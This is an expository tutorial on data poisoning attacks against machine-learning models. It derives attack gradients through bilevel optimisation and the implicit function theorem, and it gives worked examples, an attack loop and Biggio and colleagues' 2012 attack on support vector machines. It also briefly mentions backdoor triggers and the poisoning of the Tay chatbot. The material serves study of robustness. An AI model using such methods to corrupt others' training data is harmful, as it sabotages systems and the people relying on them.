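# Gradients for data poisoning from the learner's optimality conditions

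## Data poisoning as an optimisation inside an optimisation

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them serves the attacker. The attacker does not have to break into the system, because many systems learn from data that strangers supply. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online tool that looks for malware in PDF files and lets users confirm or dispute its verdict. A user who keeps sending wrong feedback could gradually corrupt the tool.

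Twitter users crudely poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, by teaching it racist and offensive remarks, so Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts the case in its history of the field. The first research attacks, from 2006 to 2010, mostly exploited weaknesses of one particular application. In one of them, the attacker sent spam full of words typical of legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would later block legitimate mail. A 2012 attack on support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin) was instead based on a mathematical problem, which was to find the most harmful of all the examples an attacker could insert.

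### Why poisoning involves retraining

Evasion is a better-known attack on machine learning than poisoning. The attacker alters an input to the trained model, for instance by misspelling the suspicious words in a spam message. The training data and the model stay fixed. If the model's output is a differentiable function of the input, the attacker can compute how the output changes with each input feature, move the input in the direction that most helps the attack, and repeat.

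Every change a poisoning attacker makes to a training example produces a different model, and the attacker has to train that model to find out what it does. Biggio and Roli write both evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems and note that gradient-based poisoning takes much more computation, because the attacker must repeatedly retrain the classifier on the modified examples.

### The bilevel problem

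A model has parameters $w$, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the attacker controls a single training example, the poisoning point $x_c$, with label $y_c$. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x_c \in \Phi} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\}, w).$$

The right-hand part is the inner problem, which is ordinary training. The learner looks for the parameters $w^*$ that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean data $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poisoning point. This loss measures the model's errors on the training data and often includes a regularisation term, which penalises large parameters. The left-hand part is the outer problem. The attacker picks $x_c$ so that the trained model has a high loss $L$ on $D_{\text{val}}$, a set of clean validation examples. The set $\Phi$ contains the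 values that $x_c$ may take. For example, a pixel must stay between black and white, and a feature recording whether a word occurs in an email must be 0 or 1.

Two simplifications are common. The attacker fixes the label $y_c$ at the start and optimises only the features. With several poisoning points, the attacker can optimise one at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycle through the set repeatedly. Researchers then measure the damage on a separate test set, because the attacker has tuned the points to the validation set, so the error there is biased.

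A bilevel problem is an outer optimisation problem that has the solution of an inner problem as a constraint. The idea comes from economics. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) traces it to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms selling the same good. One firm, the leader, can anticipate how the other, the follower, will react. Suppose each unit costs $c$ to make and sells at $p_0 - \alpha q$, where $q$ is the total output. If the leader makes $q_1$ units, the follower maximises its profit by making $(p_0 - c - \alpha q_1)/2\alpha$ units, as long as that is not negative. The leader substitutes this formula into its own profit and maximises over $q_1$. It earns $(p_0-c)^2/8\alpha$, compared with $(p_0-c)^2/9\alpha$ when neither firm can anticipate the other.

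In data poisoning, the attacker is the leader and the learner is the follower. Unlike Stackelberg's leader, the attacker usually has no formula for the follower's response, $w^*$.

### What the attacker wants and knows

The outer objective encodes the attacker's goal. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs and so maximises the loss on the whole validation set, whereas a targeted attacker wants errors only on particular examples. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write the targeted version as a minimisation with two terms. The first is the loss on clean validation examples, which keeps the model accurate on other inputs, and the second is the loss on the target examples under the labels the attacker wants them to receive. They treat backdoor attacks as a third kind, in which the poisoned model errs on any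 input that carries a trigger pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign. A backdoor attacker therefore has to tamper with test inputs as well as training data.

In problems with more than two classes the attacker may also care which wrong answer comes out. To make a digit classifier read 8s as 3s, for example, Muñoz-González and colleagues built a validation set of 8s labelled as 3s and minimised the loss on it. (Some authors reserve the word "targeted" for this case, which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

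The formula also assumes that the attacker can compute $w^*$. An attacker with full knowledge, or white-box attacker, has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge may lack the training data, in which case they can collect similar data as a surrogate. An attacker who has the data but does not know the learning algorithm can train a surrogate model, optimise the poisoning points against it, and hope that the points also harm the real model.

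Most of the work on optimal poisoning assumes a fully informed attacker. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, call this a strong assumption and a starting point. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, concede that it is unrealistic in most cases but keep it to study how a learner fares in the worst case. This is reasonable, because a learner that withstands the best attack from a fully informed attacker will withstand the same kind of attack from a less informed one. However, the argument depends on the attack being the best one, or close to it, and the best attack is hard to find.

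### Gradient, Hessian, convexity and optimality conditions

The **gradient** of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. For $f(w_1, w_2) = w_1^2 + 3w_2^2$ the gradient is $(2w_1, 6w_2)$. At the point $(1, 1)$ it equals $(2, 6)$, so a small step in $w_2$ raises $f$ three times as much as the same step in $w_1$. Gradient ascent takes small steps along the gradient to make a function larger, and gradient descent takes them in the opposite direction to make it smaller.

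The **Hessian** is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. For the same $f$, the Hessian has 2 and 6 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the surface curves three times as sharply along $w_2$ as along $w_1$. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries.

A function is **convex** if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For example, $w^2$ is convex and has one valley, but $(w^2-1)^2$ is not convex because it has a hump at $0$ between valleys at $-1$ and $1$. A function is **strongly convex** if it curves upwards by at least some fixed positive amount everywhere. A constant function is convex but not strongly convex, and every point minimises it.

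The **stationarity condition** is that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters. For example, a learner might summarise the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by the single number $w$ that minimises $(w-1)^2 + (w-2)^2 + (w-6)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $6w - 18 = 0$, so $w = 3$, the mean. Every solution of the stationarity condition is a minimum if the loss is convex, but a non-convex loss such as $(w^2-1)^2$ also satisfies the condition at $w = 0$, which is a local maximum.

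If the training problem has constraints, the gradient need not vanish at the solution. The **Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions** cover this case. Consider minimising $(w-3)^2$ subject to $w \le 2$. The answer is plainly $w = 2$, where the slope is $-2$. The KKT conditions introduce a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as the push of the constraint against the objective, and they have four parts:

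- stationarity: $2(w-3) + \lambda = 0$;
- complementary slackness: $\lambda(w-2) = 0$, so the constraint pushes only where it binds;
- primal feasibility: $w \le 2$;
- dual feasibility: $\lambda \ge 0$.

The solution is $w = 2$ with $\lambda = 2$. If the limit were 5, it would not affect the solution, and the conditions would give $w = 3$ with $\lambda = 0$. Support vector machines need this longer form of the conditions because their training problem contains inequality constraints.

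### How hard the problem is

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, as Mei and Zhu point out. This means they are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time. They remain NP-hard even when both levels are linear. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) credits Jeroslow with the first proof of this, and proves that the linear problem stays hard even if the outer level has only one variable.

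Bilevel problems become harder still when polynomials replace linear functions. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) places the polynomial case one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes, and finds that making the inner problem convex removes little of the difficulty. The favourable case is a strongly convex inner problem, which has exactly one solution. If the loss is smooth, that solution varies smoothly with the leader's choice. If the inner problem has several solutions, the bilevel problem is not fully specified until it states which of the follower's equally good answers the leader will face.

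These are worst-case results about whole classes of problems, so they do not prove that poisoning a particular spam filter is intractable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note a more common obstacle, which is that the outer problem is in general non-convex even when the inner problem is convex.

An example with one parameter is enough to see it. A learner fits a line through the origin, $y = wx$, by least squares. The clean data consist of one point, $x = 1$ with $y = 1$, so the clean slope is 1. The attacker adds a point at $x_c$ with the label $y_c = -1$. Training is strongly convex and gives

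$$w^* = \frac{1 - x_c}{1 + x_c^2}.$$

Let the attacker's objective be the squared error on the clean point, $(w^* - 1)^2$, and let $x_c$ range from $-1$ to $3$. The objective is zero at $x_c = 0$ and has a peak on either side. At the peak near $x_c = 2.41$, the fitted slope $w^*$ is about $-0.21$ and the error is about 1.46. At the peak near $x_c = -0.41$, the error is only 0.04. An attacker who climbs in small steps from $x_c = 0.2$ reaches the higher peak, but one who starts at $-0.2$ stops at the lower one.

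Gradient methods therefore guarantee only a local optimum, though restarting from several points helps. When a gradient attack is used to test a learner, the damage it achieves is a lower bound on the worst-case damage from a fully informed attacker, because the search may have missed a better attack.

### The response Jacobian and the cost of estimating it

To climb at all, the attacker needs the gradient of the outer objective with respect to $x_c$. Writing $\mathcal{A}(x_c)$ for that objective, the chain rule gives

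$$\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = \nabla_{x_c}L + \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{w}L.$$

The first term is the direct effect of $x_c$ on the validation loss. It is usually zero, because the poisoning point is not in the validation set and affects the loss only through the trained parameters. Support vector machines with kernels are an exception, since their predictions can depend directly on training points. The factor $\nabla_w L$ measures how the validation loss changes with the parameters, and it is easy to compute. The remaining factor, $\partial w^*/\partial x_c$, is the response Jacobian, which measures how each trained parameter changes with each feature of the poisoning point. Mei and Zhu identify it as the main difficulty, as do Muñoz-González and colleagues.

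For the learner that computes a mean there is no difficulty. With a poisoning point added to 1, 2 and 6, the trained parameter is $w^* = (9 + x_c)/4$ and the response is $1/4$. Ordinary linear regression also has an explicit solution. Logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs probabilities, already has none. With labels $y_i$ of $1$ or $-1$, its stationarity condition for the weight $w_j$ is

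$$-\sum_i \bigl(1 - \sigma(y_i(w^\top x_i + b))\bigr)\, y_i x_{ij} + \mu w_j = 0,$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, $b$ is a constant offset and $\mu$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The weights appear both inside $\sigma$ and outside it, and in general no algebra isolates them. The learner finds them numerically, and what the attacker gets is a list of numbers, with no formula to differentiate.

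The obvious workaround is finite differences. The attacker trains the model, records the validation loss, increases one feature of $x_c$ by a small amount $h$, trains again, and divides the change in the loss by $h$ to estimate one component of the gradient. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels, so a full gradient takes 784 retrainings on top of the first training. The gradient is valid only at the current $x_c$, so the attacker must repeat the whole procedure after each step of the attack.

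Muñoz-González and colleagues inserted up to 60 poisoning points into an MNIST training set of 1,000 images. If we assume 100 steps per point, finite differences would take about 4.7 million training runs, or nearly eight weeks at one second each. With a direct way to compute the gradient, the attacker would retrain only once per step, for a total of 6,000 training runs, or 100 minutes, plus the time to compute the gradients. Finite differences also have an accuracy problem. Training stops a little short of the exact minimum, which leaves an error in the loss. Dividing by a small $h$ magnifies that error, but if $h$ is large, the result no longer approximates the slope.

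Muñoz-González and colleagues dismiss this kind of black-box search as too demanding. Earlier attacks derived the response Jacobian from the stationarity or KKT conditions. These conditions relate $w^*$ to $x_c$ through an equation that the attacker can differentiate without first solving it for $w^*$.

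## The gradient derived from the optimality condition

Neural-network researchers were differentiating optimality conditions in the 1990s, well before anyone used the technique to poison data. They wanted to tune hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the strength of the regularisation. If regularisation is too weak, the model fits the noise in its training data, and if it is too strong, the model learns too little from the data. Practitioners usually train the model with several values and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set.

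### Tuning hyperparameters with a gradient

Trying out ten values is practical for one hyperparameter, but trying every combination of ten values for ten hyperparameters takes 10 billion training runs. Larsen, Hansen and colleagues (1996), in *Design and regularization of neural networks*, faced this problem because they gave every weight of a model its own regularisation strength. They pointed out that the validation error is an implicit function of these strengths, because the trained weights depend on them. The gradient of this function shows how to adjust all the strengths at once. To find it, they differentiated the condition that the gradient of the training cost is zero at the trained weights, which holds whatever the strengths are. The result contains the inverse of the Hessian.

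They trained the model, moved every strength a small step against the gradient, retrained, and repeated until the validation error settled. A negative strength would reward large weights, so they did not let any strength fall below zero. They tried this on a linear model with ten inputs, only three of which mattered, and 60 examples split equally between training and validation. After about 20 rounds of tuning, they retrained on all 60 examples. In 5,000 repetitions, the tuned model beat an untuned one about 96% of the time, and in those cases its error was on average 10% lower. They warned that with one hyperparameter per weight it is often possible to fit the validation set exactly, which amounts to training on it. The same group (Andersen, Larsen and colleagues) later adapted the scheme to classification networks in *Adaptive Regularization of Neural Classifiers*.

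Bengio's *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters* (2000) derived the formula for general training losses from the implicit function theorem. For quadratic losses, it gave a more efficient method, which differentiates through the Cholesky decomposition used to solve the linear equations for the trained parameters. Later authors often credit the formula to Bengio. *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021), for example, presents it as Bengio's theorem, although Larsen and colleagues had derived the same expression for regularisation strengths four years before Bengio.

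In *Efficient multiple hyperparameter learning for log-linear models*, Do, Foo and Ng called the method an "implicit differentiation trick" and used it on a program that predicts how RNA molecules fold. They sorted the program's parameters into 15 groups and gave each group its own regularisation strength. A grid search over ten values per group would have needed $10^{15}$ training runs, but their gradient method took about as much computation as 20 runs. The program's accuracy, measured as the area under a curve of sensitivity against specificity, rose from 0.617 with one shared strength to 0.641 with 15.

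None of this work concerned security, but the formula applies to anything that influences training, including the training examples. In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) learned a synthetic training set by treating every feature of every example as a hyperparameter and adjusting it to lower the validation loss, whereas a poisoning attacker adjusts features to raise it. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) combines both uses in a single problem, in which the learner tunes its regularisation to lower the validation loss while the attacker moves the poisoning points to raise it. Their gradients are the same expression, with the hyperparameters in one and the poisoning points in the other.

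### The implicit function theorem

The equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ describes a circle and relates $y$ to $x$ without giving a formula for $y$. At the point $(0.6, 0.8)$, a small change in $x$ requires a small change in $y$ to keep the equation true. We can find the rate without solving for $y$ by differentiating both sides with respect to $x$. This gives $2x + 2y\,\frac{dy}{dx} = 0$, so the slope is $-x/y = -0.75$. The method fails at $(1, 0)$, where the formula would divide by zero. The circle is vertical there, so an $x$ slightly below 1 has two matching values of $y$ and an $x$ slightly above 1 has none.

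The implicit function theorem extends this to many variables. Let $F(w, x) = 0$ be a system of $p$ equations in $p$ unknowns $w$, where $x$ is a vector of $d$ inputs. Suppose that

$$F(w_0, x_0) = 0, \qquad F \text{ has continuous first derivatives near } (w_0, x_0), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}(w_0, x_0) \text{ is invertible.}$$

Then, for $x$ close enough to $x_0$, there is exactly one continuous function $w(x)$ that starts from $w(x_0) = w_0$ and satisfies $F(w(x), x) = 0$. This function is differentiable, and

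$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

For a circle, this again gives the slope $-(2y)^{-1}(2x) = -x/y$. The word "implicit" is slightly misleading, because the theorem turns an implicit equation into an explicit formula for the derivative.

In data poisoning, $F$ is the gradient of the training loss, $w$ is the list of parameters and $x$ is the poisoning point. The equation $F = 0$ is the stationarity condition, and $\partial F/\partial w$ is the Hessian. Since $F$ is a first derivative, the training loss must have continuous second derivatives. The squared and logistic losses meet this requirement, but the usual loss of a support vector machine does not because it has a kink.

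The Hessian must also be invertible. At a minimum of the training loss, this means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. If it is flat in some direction, the equation does not determine how far the parameters move that way. If the curvature in some direction is only 0.001, the inverse multiplies an error in that direction by 1,000. Vieira warns in *Gradient-based hyperparameter optimization and the implicit function theorem* that the estimated gradient can be "temperamental" when the linear system is ill-conditioned, which happens when the loss curves far more in some directions than in others.

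The theorem is local. It gives the rate at which the trained parameters change at the current poisoning point, but not how far the attacker can move the point before that rate becomes inaccurate, or what the parameters will be after a large move.

### Deriving the gradient

Let the poisoning point $x_c$ have $d$ features and the model have $p$ parameters. After training, the stationarity condition holds:

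$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\bigl(w^*(x_c),\, x_c\bigr) = 0.$$

This is a list of $p$ equations, one per parameter. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ also covers the clean data, which the notation omits because they stay fixed. If the attacker moves $x_c$ slightly and the learner retrains, the parameters change but the gradient at the new parameters is again zero. The left-hand side is therefore zero for every $x_c$ in the neighbourhood, so its total derivative with respect to $x_c$ is also zero.

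The poisoning point enters the left-hand side in two places, directly as a training example and indirectly through the trained parameters. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $x_c$ is the sum of an indirect and a direct part:

$$\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\;\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c} \;+\; \frac{\partial \nabla_w \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_c} = 0.$$

In the last term, the attacker holds $w$ fixed at its trained value and differentiates the training gradient with respect to the features of $x_c$. The unknown is the response Jacobian $\partial w^*/\partial x_c$, and it appears linearly, even if the original equation has no algebraic solution for $w^*$. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian gives

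$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c} = -\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \nabla_w \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_c}.$$

The attacker substitutes this into the chain rule for the outer objective, $\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = \nabla_{x_c}L + (\partial w^*/\partial x_c)^\top \nabla_w L$. Transposing the product reverses the order of its factors, and the Hessian is symmetric, so the result is

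$$\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = \nabla_{x_c}L - \left(\frac{\partial \nabla_w \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1} \nabla_w L.$$

This is the implicit gradient. Every term on the right-hand side is a derivative evaluated at parameters the attacker already has, so one training run is enough to compute all $d$ components.

| Factor | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
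| $\nabla_w L$ | $p \times 1$ | how the validation loss changes with each parameter |
| $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$ | $p \times p$ | the curvature of the training loss at the trained parameters |
| $\partial \nabla_w \mathcal{L}/\partial x_c$ | $p \times d$ | how the training gradient for each parameter changes with each feature of the poisoning point |
| $\partial w^*/\partial x_c$ | $p \times d$ | how each trained parameter changes with each feature |
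| $\nabla_{x_c} L$ | $d \times 1$ | the direct effect of the poisoning point on the validation loss, usually zero |
| $\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A}$ | $d \times 1$ | the direction in which the attacker moves the point |

(Some authors, including Muñoz-González and colleagues, write the mixed second derivatives as a $d \times p$ matrix and need no transpose.)

The formula traces how a small change in one feature affects the validation loss. If the parameters stay at their old values, changing the feature makes the training gradient nonzero. The mixed derivatives measure this change in the gradient, and the inverse Hessian converts it into the parameter change that brings the gradient back to zero. The parameters move less where the training loss curves steeply than where it is nearly flat. The factor $\nabla_w L$ then converts the parameter change into a change in the validation loss.

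Only the poisoning point's own loss contributes to the mixed derivatives, because the other training examples and the regularisation term do not contain $x_c$. The Hessian sums the curvature over the whole training set, so it grows as clean data are added. A single poisoning point then has less effect, because the disturbance it causes stays about the same size.

The matrices quickly become large. A logistic classifier for MNIST digits has 784 weights and one offset for each of the ten classes, so $p = 7{,}850$ and $d = 784$. Its mixed-derivative matrix has about 6 million entries and its Hessian about 62 million, and the time to invert the Hessian grows as $p^3$.

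### The attack loop

The attacker alternates between training the model and moving the point. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the standard procedure:

1. Choose a starting point $x_c$ and a label $y_c$.
2. Train the model on the clean data together with $(x_c, y_c)$.
3. Compute the implicit gradient at the trained parameters.
4. Update the point by $x_c \leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\bigl(x_c + \eta\,\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A}\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
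5. Return to step 2, and stop when the objective rises by less than a small threshold $\varepsilon$.

To choose a starting point, they copied a training example and changed its label. The copy is already a valid input, and its wrong label helps the attack from the start. For the attack that made 8s look like 3s, they copied only 3s and 8s, since no other digit was involved. The attacker minimises the objective in this attack, so the update subtracts the gradient.

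The symbol $\Pi_\Phi$ stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set $\Phi$ with the nearest point inside it. If each feature has a lower and an upper limit, projection clips each feature to its limits. For example, a pixel that is already white stays white even if the gradient would brighten it. Larsen and colleagues handled negative regularisation strengths similarly.

Projection works badly for features that can only be 0 or 1, such as the 54 word indicators in the spam dataset that Muñoz-González and colleagues used. Rounding after every step would undo the step unless it changed some feature by more than one half. An attacker can instead let these features take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and round them at the end, but the rounded point may do less damage than the one the search found.

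In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attacked linear regression and chose the step size by line search, which tries different distances along the gradient and keeps a good one. They moved the poisoning points one at a time and retrained the model after each move, so that the gradient for the next point reflected the earlier moves. Several poisoning points can reinforce each other this way, but each pass through the set requires at least one training run per point.

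### A worked example

Ridge regression is least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights. With one parameter and no offset, its predictions are $wx$, and its training loss here is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2.$$

The clean data are the points $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, which lie on a line of slope 1. The attacker adds a point at $x_c$ with the label $-1$. The stationarity condition is

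$$\underbrace{(w - 1)}_{\text{from }(1,1)} + \underbrace{2(2w - 2)}_{\text{from }(2,2)} + \underbrace{x_c(w x_c + 1)}_{\text{from the poisoning point}} + \underbrace{w}_{\text{penalty}} = 0,$$

which simplifies to $(6 + x_c^2)\,w - (5 - x_c) = 0$. This model is simple enough to solve, so we can check the implicit route against the explicit one. The solution is

$$w^* = \frac{5 - x_c}{6 + x_c^2}.$$

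At $x_c = 1$ the trained slope is $w^* = 4/7$, or about 0.571. Without the poisoning point it would be $5/6$. On the explicit route, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{dw^*}{dx_c} = \frac{-(6 + x_c^2) - 2x_c(5 - x_c)}{(6 + x_c^2)^2} = \frac{-7 - 8}{49} = -\frac{15}{49}.$$

For the implicit route we need only two second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian is the derivative of the stationarity condition with respect to $w$, which is $6 + x_c^2 = 7$. The mixed derivative is its derivative with respect to $x_c$ with $w$ held fixed, which is $2wx_c + 1 = 15/7$. Therefore

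$$\frac{dw^*}{dx_c} = -\frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{15}{7} = -\frac{15}{49}.$$

The implicit calculation used the number $4/7$ but not the formula for $w^*$. Logistic regression has no such formula, so the attacker would take the value of $w^*$ from the training program and calculate the gradient in the same way.

Suppose that the attacker wants a large error at the validation point $(1, 1)$ and measures it by $L = \frac{1}{2}(w - 1)^2$. Then $\nabla_w L = w^* - 1 = -3/7$, and the attacker's gradient is

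$$\nabla_{x_c}\mathcal{A} = \left(-\frac{15}{49}\right)\left(-\frac{3}{7}\right) = \frac{45}{343} \approx 0.131.$$

It is positive, so the attacker should move the point to the right. This lowers the slope further below 1 and raises the error.

In this example, the derivative predicts the slope well only for small changes in $x_c$. Linear extrapolation from $x_c = 1$ gives a slope of 0.5408 at $x_c = 1.1$, and retraining gives 0.5409. At $x_c = 3$, extrapolation gives $-0.04$, but the true value is 0.13. The formula also assumes that training has reached the exact minimum. If training stopped early, at $w = 0.6$, the same calculation would give a gradient of 0.126, about 4% too small. That error matters little here, but a nearly singular Hessian could magnify it.

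The response is smaller when the Hessian is larger. If the data contained ten copies of each clean point, the Hessian at $x_c = 1$ would be 52 and the response would fall from $-0.31$ to $-0.06$. If the penalty were ten times stronger instead, the Hessian would be 16 and the response $-0.09$. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues likewise found that a penalty on squared weights partly mitigates poisoning. However, the stronger penalty would pull the slope well below 1 even without an attack.

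Now let the attacker run the loop with a step size of 5 and with $x_c$ confined to the interval from $-3$ to $3$. Starting from 1, it goes as follows:

| Updates so far | $x_c$ | $w^*$ | Validation loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 1.656 | 0.383 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 2.457 | 0.211 | 0.311 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.376 | 0.104 |

The third update would take the point to 3.12, but projection brings it back to 3. Although the gradient there is still positive, every further step would also end at 3, so the loss stops rising and the loop ends.

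The gradient at $-1$ is small and negative, about $-0.015$, so an attacker who starts there moves left. After 11 updates the point reaches $-3$, where the loss is 0.109, less than a third of the loss at the other end. As in the earlier least-squares example, the outer problem has two local peaks even though training is strongly convex. The low point between them is near $x_c = -0.57$, and the peak the attacker reaches depends on which side of it they start.

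### Why convexity matters

The derivation replaced "the learner minimises the training loss" with "the gradient of the training loss is zero". For a differentiable convex loss, these statements are equivalent because a convex function never falls below any of its tangents, and the tangent at a stationary point is horizontal.

A convex loss can be flat along some direction, so its Hessian may not be invertible. Do and colleagues avoided this by adding a quadratic penalty on every parameter, which makes the training problem strictly convex and its solution unique. A penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ adds $\mu$ to the curvature in every direction, so a smooth convex loss with this penalty always has an invertible Hessian. In the ridge example, the penalty contributed 1 to the total curvature of 7.

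Without convexity, the equation can describe something that training would never produce. Take the loss $\frac{1}{4}w^4 - \frac{1}{2}w^2 - xw$, where $x$ plays the part of the poisoning data. Its stationarity condition is $w^3 - w - x = 0$, and implicit differentiation gives

$$\frac{dw}{dx} = \frac{1}{3w^2 - 1}.$$

At $x = 0$ the condition has three solutions. Two are local minima of the loss, at $w = -1$ and $w = 1$, and the formula gives a response of $1/2$ at each. The third, $w = 0$, is the local maximum between them. The formula gives $-1$ there, which correctly describes how the maximum moves as $x$ changes but does not describe the response of a learner that minimises the loss.

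Even in a valley, the formula can miss the most important change. The valley near $-1$ is deeper when $x$ is slightly negative, and the one near $1$ is deeper when $x$ is slightly positive. A learner that always found the global minimum would jump between them as $x$ passed zero, changing its parameter by about 2. The derivative on either side of the jump is still about $1/2$, so an attacker who relied on it would not know that a tiny change in the data could move the model so far.

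The formula can still be useful for a non-convex model if each retraining leads back to the same valley, because the theorem requires only a stationary point with an invertible Hessian. Larsen and colleagues used it this way in 1996 on a network with 15 hidden neurons that predicted a chaotic time series. The attacker can be less sure of the gradient than with a convex model, because a victim who starts training from different random weights may end up in another valley, where the gradient is different. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, the gradient-based poisoning attacks before their 2017 work all targeted learners with convex training problems.

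## The 2012 attack on support vector machines

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) were the first to poison a learner with an implicit gradient. The usual loss of a support vector machine (SVM) has a kink, so they differentiated the KKT conditions instead of the plain stationarity condition. The paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award in 2022. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning.

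### Margin, hinge loss and kernel

A linear SVM gives each input the score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and predicts class $1$ or $-1$ according to the sign. The boundary between the classes is where the score is zero. The strip where the score lies between $-1$ and $1$ is the margin. Its width is $2/\lVert w\rVert$, so small weights mean a wide margin. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \bigl(1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr)_+,$$

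where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. The term in the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a training point on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and it grows in a straight line as the point moves into the margin and across the boundary. For example, a point with $y_i f(x_i) = 0.4$ has a loss of 0.6, and one with $y_i f(x_i) = -1$ has a loss of 2. The constant $C$ sets how much the learner cares about these losses compared with a wide margin.

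The hinge loss has a kink at $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, the edge of the margin. A trained SVM usually has several training points exactly there, and they fix the position of the decision boundary. The loss is linear on either side of the kink, so a Hessian computed away from it would contain no information about these points.

The KKT conditions do contain them. They give each training point a multiplier $\alpha_i$ between $0$ and $C$, also called a dual variable, which measures how hard the point pushes on the boundary. The trained weights are $w = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j x_j$, so the score of an input depends on the training points only through dot products $x_j \cdot x$. An SVM can replace the dot product with a kernel $K(x_j, x)$, a function that equals a dot product in some richer space of features, and so draw curved boundaries without ever constructing that space. The score becomes

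$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b.$$

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K(x, x') = e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}$, is a common choice. It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows.

Write $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$ for how far a point lies beyond the edge of the margin. The KKT conditions sort the training points into three sets:

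| Set | Dual variable | $g_i$ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| margin support vectors | $0 < \alpha_i < C$ | zero | exactly on the edge of the margin |
| error support vectors | $\alpha_i = C$ | negative | inside the margin or on the wrong side |
| reserve points | $\alpha_i = 0$ | positive | on the correct side, outside the margin |

One more condition, $\sum_j y_j\alpha_j = 0$, requires the weights $\alpha_j$ to have the same total in each class. A reserve point has zero weight, so deleting it and retraining would produce the same classifier. An error support vector has the maximum weight, $C$.

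### The equilibrium

The attack borrows its central idea from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's 2001 paper *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, which showed how to add one example to a trained SVM without retraining from scratch. The new example's dual variable starts at zero. Raising it alone would move the margin support vectors off the edge of the margin, so the other dual variables and the offset $b$ must change to keep them there. While the three sets stay the same, a system of linear equations determines these changes. Cauwenberghs and Poggio call them "adiabatic", a word physicists use for a change slow enough that the system stays in equilibrium.

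Eventually a point reaches the limit of its set, for example when a margin vector's variable hits $0$ or $C$, or when a reserve point reaches the margin. Cauwenberghs and Poggio calculate how far the new example's variable can increase before any point must change sets. They increase it by that amount, move the point that reached its limit to its new set, and continue. The procedure stops when the new example reaches the edge of the margin or its variable reaches $C$. The result is the exact solution for the enlarged data set.

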